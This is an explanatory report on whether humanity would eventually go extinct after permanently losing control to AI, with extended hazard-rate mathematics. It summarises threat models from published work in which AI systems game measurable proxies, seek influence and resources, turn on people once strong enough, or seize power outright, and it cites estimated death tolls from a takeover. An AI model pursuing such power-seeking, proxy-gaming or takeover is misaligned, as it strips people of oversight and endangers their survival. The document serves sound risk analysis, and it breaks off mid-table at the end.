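# Cumulative extinction risk for humans who can no longer reduce their own risks

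## The scenario: people survive but no longer decide

Cumulative extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out within a given period. It depends on each year's hazard rate, which is the chance that humanity goes extinct that year if it has survived until then. People now lower that rate by tracking asteroids, making vaccines and rebuilding after disasters. Such work is called mitigation, which means lowering a hazard rate by preventing a threat, responding to it or recovering from it.

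Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could change who does that work, or whether anyone does it. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with people misusing AI or with a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize power against their makers' wishes and perhaps kill everyone. A smaller literature describes a slower change in which people stay alive, and many grow richer, but they permanently lose control of the decisions that shape the world. Humanity would still face asteroids, diseases and whatever new dangers AI brings, but could do little about any of them. The worry is that humans would eventually die out even if nobody tried to kill them.

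### Losing control without a fight

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), described an influential version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano thinks catastrophe probably won't match the stock image of a malicious machine catching its makers off guard. Part 1 of the essay starts from the more mundane fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes far more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevents. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it is very good at improving measures like the number of reported crimes but much less help with goals that nobody knows how to score.

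People automate tasks using proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. The proxies work for a while, then stop tracking the real goal. Christiano imagines companies that profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police systems that reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and at first patch the measures. As the system grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate that too, again with a measurable target. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so there is honest disagreement about whether anything has gone wrong, and people may never all agree that it has. By the end, human values are one of many forces shaping what happens, and not an especially strong one.

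Christiano's scenario requires alignment to fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same outcome without that assumption. It argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today. The paper attributes this partly to deliberate steering, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly to these systems' need for people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

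When AI does the work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it. Competition then pushes them out, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and armies and ministries face much the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect that trying to use whichever system still serves people to rein in the others would backfire. For example, if the state taxed AI profits to support everyone who had lost a job, citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue.

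Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may live very well, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past societies, however monstrous, ran on human beings, and those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. A society that runs on machines could keep functioning without meeting those needs.

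It is unclear how permanent this loss of control would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume that AI progress continues without interruption and that people never challenge it. This is a fair criticism of such accounts in general, but less fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gives a reason to expect resistance to fail. That reason is an argument from incentives, however, and no one has observed their full effects.

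Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, had already noticed the same gap in Christiano's version and proposed five mechanisms that could close it. Short-term competition, the capture of regulators and uncertainty about whether things are going badly would all delay a correction. Dependence on AI systems that society can't function without, together with opposition from the systems themselves, would make the loss permanent. Clarke's closest precedent is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, trade at first left the Māori better off, and confiscation and war came later. The Māori lost much of their control over their future but did not die out, so the case is a precedent for disempowerment but not for extinction.

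### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In permanent disempowerment, people remain alive but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the world's course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also lists irreversible civilisational collapse as an endpoint, in which people survive but can never again sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation.

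Catastrophe and disempowerment are easy to confuse with extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki take care to separate them. A catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. People are spread across the globe and differ in how much they rely on modern infrastructure, so the fall of every government would not be enough to explain how the last survivor died. Disempowerment is even further from extinction, since a disempowered population could be large, healthy and prosperous. Humanity could also go extinct while fully in charge of its affairs, for example in an impact that it saw coming but could not stop.

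Sienicki and Sienicki also set a demanding standard for permanence. People must have lost every realistic way of taking decisions back from machines; handing the decisions over, or depending on machines for a long time, is not enough. They add that avoiding extinction for a finite period is different from avoiding it in the long run, and that a probability of either means little unless the period is stated. Much of what follows depends on this point.

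"Disempowerment" also needs some unpacking. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024):

- Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

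Disenfranchisement, domination and incapacitation can occur separately. People could live comfortably, with nobody ordering them about, and still have no say in what happens to the planet. Permanent disempowerment means permanent disenfranchisement, with or without domination or incapacitation. Bales argues that many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement removes this safeguard for human survival. The argument assumes that AI systems have no concern for human flourishing. Bales adopts this assumption for the sake of analysis and personally doubts that AI will seek power insatiably.

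Vladimir Nesov points out in *Levels of Doom* (2025) that "doom" can mean disempowerment or extinction, and that the word doesn't specify when to check which has happened. As a result, people often argue at cross purposes. Someone who expects AI systems to keep people alive will dismiss a warning about extinction, even though much of the reasoning behind it would still support a warning about disempowerment. Nesov grants that some AI systems might care just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form, "at least for a while". The argument from cumulative risk is about how long such preservation can last.

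### Does the gradual scenario end in extinction anyway?

People who have thought about the gradual scenario disagree widely about whether it would end in extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, is at the pessimistic end. In a 2024 forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put at 50% the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some mix of them. Critch expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is a plausible result.

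In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) were more hopeful about Part 1 of Christiano's story, giving a "maybe 50:50" chance that AI systems would leave some people alone, though still mostly disempowered. The systems in that story aim to make the world look good on a broad set of measures, including reported life satisfaction, and it would be hard to kill everyone without affecting those measures. Clarke and Martin see much less protection when the target is cruder, such as maximum industrial output, because the systems could use up drinking water or oxygen and still meet it.

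A commenter raised a more basic objection under a short summary of Christiano's essay that Clarke posted in *Sam Clarke's Shortform* in October 2021. The commenter found it alarmist to write, without further argument, that humans would most likely go extinct. They argued that people can manage their own survival unless something actively exterminates them or AI activity causes a massive disruption as a by-product. The disputed claim now appears in Clarke's summary of Part 2 of Christiano's story, in which AI systems seek influence and turn on people once they are strong enough. Clarke defended it for that scenario, arguing that training would tend to produce systems that acquire resources, since doing well in training is a good way of getting them. The objection is stronger for Part 1, where the systems pursue rough versions of human goals, and Clarke conceded in the same thread that such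 systems might leave people alone.

The objection is partly right, since people lived for a very long time without any influence over the planet's course and can farm a valley without having a vote. But it assumes no extermination and no massive disruption, and humanity can survive indefinitely only if both conditions hold every year. Another comment in the thread describes how they might fail. If AI systems one day begin taking the Solar System apart for materials, humanity will survive only if something deliberately maintains it. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's 2020 essay, expected people to die as a side effect of AI activity or in the crossfire between AI systems, though he allowed that this might not happen for decades.

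All of these figures are personal guesses. For this report, the main limitation of Clarke and Martin's 50:50 estimate is that it has no date. The estimate would be the same whether the people whom AI systems leave alone last a century or a million years.

### Deaths in a takeover are a separate risk

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. Greenblatt puts the expected death toll at about half of everyone alive and the chance of literal extinction at roughly 25%. About 15 percentage points of that extinction risk come from industrial expansion, in which AI-run industry boils the oceans or strips the biosphere and people die as a by-product. Killing that helps the takeover succeed contributes up to 5 points, and AI systems with an active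 motive to kill people contribute about 4.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so the figures are rough. Greenblatt counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it and the last person dies within 300 years. The 25% therefore excludes a disease that kills the last powerless survivors in the year 3000, or an asteroid 40,000 years from now.

This gives a clean way to separate two risks that people often run together. A takeover happens once and carries a one-off chance, *q*, of killing everyone. Afterwards there is a hazard rate, which applies again every year for as long as anyone is left. The chance that humanity is still alive *t* years after the takeover and its immediate consequences are over is then

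(1 − *q*) × *S*(*t*),

where *S*(*t*) is the survival probability over those *t* years for the people who came through. With Greenblatt's guess of 0.25 for *q*, the product can never exceed 0.75, however safe the world becomes later. (The split is a little untidy, since industrial damage could build up over many generations.) In a gradual loss of control *q* might be close to zero, because there is no takeover to die in. *S*(*t*) matters in both cases.

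### The argument

The argument from cumulative risk concerns *S*(*t*) alone. It has four premises:

1. Humanity survives indefinitely only if its hazard rate comes close to zero and stays there.
2. Some hazards to humanity persist after people lose control.
3. People who have lost control can no longer reduce those hazards.
4. Nobody else will reliably reduce them on people's behalf.

If all four are true, extinction follows eventually.

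Long-term survival requires a near-zero extinction rate because any constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, adds up to near-certainty over a long enough time. It is hard to deny that asteroids and eruptions would remain hazards, since they don't depend on who runs the world. Whether dangers created by AI systems would persist is more open to dispute. People could also lose some of their ability to reduce these risks without losing all of it. A village with no say in world affairs can still quarantine itself against a plague if it has kept its land and tools, so how much people can protect themselves depends a good deal on whether they are incapacitated as well as disenfranchised.

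The fourth premise is the one optimists will reject. AI systems might shield people because they care about them a little, or because the same danger threatens the machines. The word "reliably" makes the premise easier to defend than it looks, since the premise would still hold if protection worked for ten thousand years and then lapsed. It also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because without an estimate of the hazard rate, "eventually" could mean three centuries or a hundred million years.

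## How small yearly risks add up

Suppose that humanity faces the same hazard rate, *h*, every year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − *h*. To be alive after two years, people must get through the first and then the second, which has a probability of (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*). Each further year multiplies the answer by 1 − *h* again, so the survival probability after *T* years is

*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*)^*T*.

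When *h* is small, this is about e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000. At a lower constant rate, the chance of survival falls more slowly but still approaches zero.

The chance of survival depends only on the product *hT*, so keeping the same odds over a span a thousand times longer requires a yearly rate a thousand times lower. The table gives the highest constant yearly rate that allows a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of survival.

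| Span | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.44 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 99.5 billion |

A risk that sounds reassuringly low can be far too high over long periods. Nobody would notice a risk of 0.1% per century (about 1 in 100,000 per year) in a lifetime. But a million years contains 10,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045%. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* gets the same figure from the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, which put the risk of extinction at 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about a 0.0045%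 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Another post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, starts from 0.001% per thousand years and gets the same result after a billion years. The answers agree because *hT*, the risk rate multiplied by the length of time, is 10 in each case.

If the rate is constant, past survival doesn't lower future risk. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose expected remaining life doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Similarly, people who had survived a million years would be no safer in the next million.

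David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which the risk per century, *r*, stays constant. Humanity then completes an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, which is four if *r* is 20% and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

A later paper, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), argues that other writers overlook this arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that reducing the chance of existential catastrophe by one hundred-millionth would be enormously valuable, because so many people could live in the next billion years. (An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.) Thorstad replies that this reduction sounds tiny but applies to cumulative risk. At a constant rate, even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting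 a billion years requires a risk below 2 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives 1.8.) Many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times higher.

The reply depends on the rate staying constant, so it is weaker than it looks. Someone can consistently believe that the risk is 20% this century and that humanity has a good chance of lasting a billion years, if they expect later centuries to be extremely safe.

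### Several dangers at once

Humanity faces more than one danger. If the dangers are independent and have yearly risks *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, the chance of escaping all of them in a given year is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃) and so on. When the risks are small, this is almost exactly 1 minus their sum. The total yearly risk is therefore close to the sum of the separate risks, and lowering the smaller ones cannot bring it below the largest.

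As an invented example, suppose AI accidents carry an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, pandemics 1 in 100,000, and asteroids and eruptions together 1 in 10 million. Humanity would then have about a 33% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Eliminating pandemics, asteroids and eruptions would raise that chance only to 37%, while halving the risk of AI accidents alone would raise it to 55%.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a published estimate of the value of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On one of their models, each year of future life saved would cost between $18 and $50, but they assumed that nothing else would wipe out humanity in the next million years. Thorstad splits the total risk into biological and non-biological parts, *r* = *b* + *n*, and the spending reduces only *b*.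 The cost stays at $18 to $50 if the total risk is 1% per century, but rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if it is 20%, because humanity, if saved from a plague, would probably soon die out from something else.

Eliminating a risk adds more years to humanity's average future when the other risks are already small. If a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 remains, eliminating a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds about 900 years. If the remaining risk is only 1 in a million, eliminating the same risk adds about 900,000 years.

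In practice, dangers are not fully independent. A war might release a pathogen, or a famine might leave too few people to survive an eruption. We can still assign each extinction to one cause and add up the rates, but lowering one rate may also lower another.

People who can't protect themselves would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years only if their extinction risk from all dangers combined were no more than 1 in 9.5 million per year. AI systems that deflected every asteroid and cured every disease would still fall far short of that standard if their own conflicts carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of human extinction each year.

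### What surviving forever requires

The hazard rate can change from year to year. If *h*(*t*) is the rate in year *t*, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the yearly survival chances, (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)) × …. If every *h*(*t*) is below 1, this product is above zero if and only if the sum of all the hazard rates is finite.

The chance of surviving a year with extinction rate *h* is 1 − *h*, which is never more than e^(−*h*), so the chance of surviving a run of years is at most e raised to minus the sum of their rates. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. The chance of extinction over any run of years is also at most the sum of the rates in those years. If the sum of all future rates is finite, the rates after some date add up to less than one half, so humanity has at least an even chance of surviving forever if it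 reaches that date. Its chance of reaching the date is above zero, because only finitely many years come before it and extinction is not certain in any of them.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the same condition for a hazard rate that varies continuously, using the area under the rate's curve instead of the sum. This sum or area is the cumulative hazard. It can be any size, but cumulative risk is a probability, so it can't exceed 1.

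If the extinction risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the rates would be 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. Humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

A risk of 1%/*t* in century *t* (1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third) also falls towards zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. This is because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. However, the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is about 91%, and the chance of surviving a billion years is about 85%. The chance falls to 50% after nearly 10^32 years, far longer than the universe's current age of less than 14 billion years.

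Humanity can therefore have a good chance of surviving for a million years but a poor chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk starts at 20% per century and halves each century, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving a million years and about the same chance of surviving forever, because nearly all the danger comes early. Under the 1%/*t* risk, humanity has a 91% chance of surviving a million years but no chance of surviving forever.

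No observer could reliably tell which kind of world they lived in, because the difference may show up only in a distant future that nobody can measure. For example, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 91% whether the risk in century *t* is 1%/*t* or 1%/*t*^1.01. But the chance of surviving forever is zero in the first case and about 37% in the second, where the risks add up to a finite total.

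*Survival Strategies* (David Eubanks, 2008) treats a hard drive's data, a species and a civilisation alike, as things that either survive the year or don't. If the yearly chance of survival stays fixed below 100%, the chance of lasting forever is zero, so the yearly chance has to rise towards certainty. Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly odds "survivable" if it leaves some chance of lasting forever. The odds can rise towards certainty and still not be survivable, as the 1%/*t* risk shows.

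Eubanks also proposes a unit called "years at risk", the number of years at the initial yearly risk that would be as deadly as an endless future of falling risk. If the first year's survival chance is *p*, and each later year's chance is the previous year's raised to a power *b* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *b*) years. With *b* = 0.6, for instance, an infinite future is as dangerous as two and a half years at the initial risk. The risk that starts at 1% and halves each century is equivalent to about two centuries at 1% followed by no risk.

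The odds of survival could keep rising in two ways. One is to make independent copies. Eubanks shows that adding one backup a year is enough, unless some constant risk threatens all the backups at once. The other is for a single system to keep getting better at predicting and controlling its surroundings, but Eubanks warns that a system that can rewrite itself might delete its own commitment to staying alive. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, so none can guarantee that an arbitrary self-modifying system will keep that commitment. Eubanks grants that people may still be able to check particular programs. The theorem also doesn't show how often systems would delete the commitment, so it isn't evidence of a high hazard rate.

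### Will the rate fall fast enough?

A single drop in the hazard rate, even a very large one, isn't enough for survival forever. Thorstad models the hope that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a limited number of centuries and then stays at a low constant rate. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries, people have about a 33% chance of surviving them. What they gain by surviving depends on the later rate. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to treating a later risk of 0.0001 per century as small. At that rate, the chance of surviving a further million years is 37%, but over a billion years the cumulative hazard is about 1,000 and the chance of survival is roughly 1 in 10^434.

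Rare lapses have the same effect. Suppose AI systems protect people perfectly for 999 centuries out of every thousand, and in the remaining century the risk of extinction is 1%. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting a million years, and effectively none of lasting a billion.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety keeps improving but may not improve fast enough to make permanent survival possible. Better tools and policies lower the hazard rate in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², while new technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*. If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), about 14%. If *k* is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but the cumulative hazard is infinite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

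Freezing technology wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also hold the hazard rate constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well have been lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write more generally that stagnation is perfectly safe only if no risky technology exists already. An unchanging life under AI rule would have the same weakness, because the probability of survival keeps falling under any constant hazard rate above zero.

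They expect the rate to fall because people value extra consumption less and staying alive more as they grow richer, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise at first and fall later, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". This requires a planner who values human survival and controls the spending. People who have permanently lost influence don't control the spending, so this works for them only if AI systems value human survival.

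The rate could also go up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a hazard rate that rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the rate every year. Suppose, for example, that the rate starts near zero and rises by one in a billion annually. Humanity would have about a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 100,000. In another version of the model, the rate rises towards a ceiling. This lowers the risk, but the yearly risks still add up to infinity over time.

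### When nobody knows the rate

All these calculations treat the hazard rate as known. Nobody knows what it would be for a disempowered humanity, and that uncertainty changes the result a great deal.

When the yearly extinction rate is uncertain, the right way to estimate humanity's chance of survival is to calculate it for each possible rate and then average the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 100 million per year and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. Humanity's chance of lasting a million years is 99% at the low rate and practically zero at the high rate, so the overall chance is about 10%. Averaging the two rates first would give a constant rate of about 1 in 11,000 per year, and a survival probability of only about 1 in 10^39.

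The last column of the next table shows the effective hazard rate, the yearly risk a reasonable person would assign after humanity had survived that long.

| Years survived | Chance of surviving that long | Chance if the average rate were certain | Effective hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 41% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 50,000 | 11% | 1% | 1 in 175,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 20 million |
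| 1 million | 10% | 1 in 10^39 | 1 in 100 million |

The effective rate falls only because the observer learns more. Neither of the possible rates changes, so the world is no safer. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) reports that, in general, the combined rate for two constant rates declines towards the lower one. Ord explains that each year of survival is evidence against the high rate, so the estimate gradually moves towards the low rate.

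*Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high. If the two views are equally likely to be right, and Ng's rate is taken to be 0.01%, humanity has about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Using the average of the two rates, 0.055%, would give a chance of only 0.4%.

Often people can't narrow the question down to two candidate rates. A convenient way to represent broader uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers with a shape α and a scale set by β. Its average is α/β. Averaging e^(−*ht*) over all the possible values of *h* gives

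*S*(*t*) = (β/(β + *t*))^α.

Statisticians call this a Lomax distribution of lifetimes. *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) gives its effective hazard rate as α/(β + *t*), which falls over time. The probability of survival declines as a power of time, much more slowly than the exponential decline under a known rate.

Each row below has the same average rate, 1 in 10,000 per year. A smaller α means more uncertainty about the true rate.

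| Belief about the rate | Even chance of extinction by | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 6,900 years | 4 in 10^44 |
| α = 2, β = 20,000 years | 8,300 years | 0.04% |
| α = 1, β = 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 1% |
| α = 0.5, β = 5,000 years | 15,000 years | 7% |

The date by which humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct barely changes, but the chance of surviving a million years changes by more than forty orders of magnitude. Almost all of the chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that the true extinction rate is very low.

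Researchers in other fields found the same mathematics independently. With α = 1 the formula becomes 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is 1/β. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits this result to Sozou and applies it to an animal that stores food without knowing how likely other animals are to steal it. Economists use the same mathematics to decide how much less a distant benefit is worth than an immediate one. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) used the opinions of 2,160 economists and found that even if each believes in a constant discount rate, their disagreement makes the effective rate decline significantly over time.

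Ord gives the most general treatment in work on the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to produce this effect, without the common explanation that old things have grown tougher. If the rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum *K*, the probability of surviving to time *t* is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is soon close to 1/(*Kt*). A hazard rate that rises as a power of time gives a similar result if its scale is uncertain in the same way, but the effect disappears if the rate rises exponentially.

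It also fades if the rate has a floor. Ord shows that if the true rate is certain to be above some positive number, however small, the chance of survival eventually goes back to falling exponentially. In the two-rate example, the floor is 1 in 100 million per year. The 10% chance of survival hardly changes between 100,000 years and a million, but by a billion years it has dropped to about 1 in 220,000. For humanity, any danger that no amount of protection could remove would set a floor.

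Uncertainty about the size of a constant rate therefore greatly raises the probability of surviving a million years without improving the odds of surviving forever. The survival probability given by the gamma formula still goes to zero as *t* grows, because the effective hazard rates have an infinite sum. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if there is some probability that the cumulative hazard is finite.

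*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mainly argues that people should give some credence to humanity reaching a state in which the risk per century is approximately zero, perhaps with the help of very advanced AI. The post supposes a 10% chance that such a state is possible and a 10% chance that humanity survives long enough to reach it. Together these give about a 1% chance of an extremely long future, however high the risk is in other scenarios. The arithmetic is correct, and it defeats any claim that long survival has astronomically small odds, but the conclusion depends on the credences assumed. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was "just my subjective judgement".

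Ord warns against relying too heavily on such tails. With α at 1 or below, the average survival time is infinite, although humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within 10,000 or 15,000 years in the examples above. The average is infinite only because of survival times far beyond any data, and something the model leaves out could cut them short. For example, Bostrom's scenario assumes that the Earth becomes less habitable after about a billion years. People with no way to leave the planet couldn't count on surviving much longer than that.

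Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that the yearly risk of extinction is low, but only for dangers that stay the same after people lose control. Humans have lived through roughly 300,000 years of asteroids and eruptions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 per year. That record is not evidence about the risk from conflicts between AI systems or from industry that doesn't need people. Evidence from surviving those dangers starts to accumulate only when people lose control.

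Confidence in long-term survival would build up slowly. Suppose someone starts with Ord's flat uncertainty, in which the new extinction rate could be anything from zero to a high maximum. After *t* years without extinction, their effective hazard rate is about 1/*t*, and the probability they assign to surviving another *T* years is about *t*/(*t* + *T*). On the survival record alone, a thousand years under AI rule would justify only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million, and reaching 90% would take nine million years. Better evidence about how the AI systems work could justify much more confidence.

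## What people lose when they cannot act on risk

A hazard rate depends on how dangerous the world is and on what people do about the dangers. We need to separate the threats from the defences to see how disempowerment would change the rate.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a threat must get through before it can kill everyone:

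- Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening at all.
- Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global.
- Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, because some people survive and rebuild.

They calculate the chance that a given threat causes extinction as *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. To turn this into a hazard rate, we can split *c* into the yearly frequency of potentially fatal threats, *f*, and the chance that prevention fails, *a*:

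*h* = *f* × *a* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose a potentially fatal threat arises once in 10,000 years on average, and each of the three layers stops 90% of the threats that reach it. One threat in a thousand gets through all three, so the hazard rate is 1 in 10 million per year, compared with 1 in 10,000 per year without the layers.

| Working layers | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving a million years |
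|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10^44 |

The more threats a layer stops, the more its loss raises the risk. Losing a layer that stops half of all threats doubles the hazard rate, while losing one that stops 99.9% multiplies it by a thousand. Some layers do almost nothing against certain threats. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, because any catastrophe it caused would almost certainly be global. Losing the ability to respond would therefore make little difference, but losing the ability to deflect the asteroid or store food could make a lot.

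Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already gone wrong. A war that starts a pandemic may also close the laboratories that would have made a vaccine. Suppose each layer still stops 90% of threats overall, but 1% of threats disable all three layers at once. About 1 threat in 93 now gets through, instead of 1 in 1,000, and the hazard rate is about 11 times as high. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their formula, but they describe a real example on a smaller scale. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, was possible only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, leaving it too congested for planes to taxi on separate routes.

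They also warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone, so the speed of recovery matters. If a global catastrophe happens once in 10,000 years and people need a century to recover, a second one will strike during about 1% of recoveries, or about once in a million years. If recovery takes a thousand years, this will happen about once in 100,000 years.

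### What disempowerment does to the layers

Permanent disempowerment could weaken all three layers at once. Prevention would probably weaken most, because deflecting asteroids, regulating laboratories and keeping the peace all require influence over distant events. People would also lose a kind of prevention they rarely notice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid or discourage activities that hurt them, so an activity that harms many people must either need little human help or somehow overcome this resistance. An economy run by machines needs little human help, so this resistance would stop working.

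People would keep some capacity for response. A town could still isolate the sick, but it couldn't develop a vaccine without laboratories or close a border it didn't control. Resilience depends most on land, tools and practical knowledge, and least on political influence. In Bales's terms, disenfranchised people might keep most of their resilience, while incapacitated people would lose it too. With the invented numbers above, that loss would raise the hazard rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

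Losing the ability to act on risk closely fits what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a "capability risk", which permanently removes some ability that a society needs to survive. One of their examples is a move to a social structure that can't adapt to new circumstances. They think such a loss might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. The eventual cause could be something that a capable civilisation would have dealt with easily.

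### Spreading out

People can also lower their hazard rate by living in many places, so that no single disaster reaches everyone. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how many copies of something are enough when lost copies can be restored from surviving ones. Their argument applies to human settlements if people from surviving settlements can rebuild destroyed ones.

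Let μ be the chance that a disaster destroys a given settlement in a given period. If the settlements are independent, the chance of losing all *N* of them in the same period is μ^*N*. If *N* is fixed, this risk stays constant and extinction is eventually certain. To avoid this, *N* has to grow, but it can grow extremely slowly.

Suppose that the number of settlements in period *t* is the logarithm of *t* to some base *a*. The chance of losing them all in that period is then

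μ^(log_*a* *t*) = 1/*t*^*b*, where *b* = ln(1/μ)/ln(*a*).

These risks have a finite sum, which is what survival forever requires, whenever *b* is greater than 1. That happens when *a* is smaller than 1/μ. (The formula gives too few settlements at the very beginning, so people would need to start with a few extra.)

For example, suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of being destroyed per century, and people start with three settlements and add two more each time their history becomes ten times longer.

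| Centuries | Settlements | Chance of losing all of them, per century | Cumulative hazard over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
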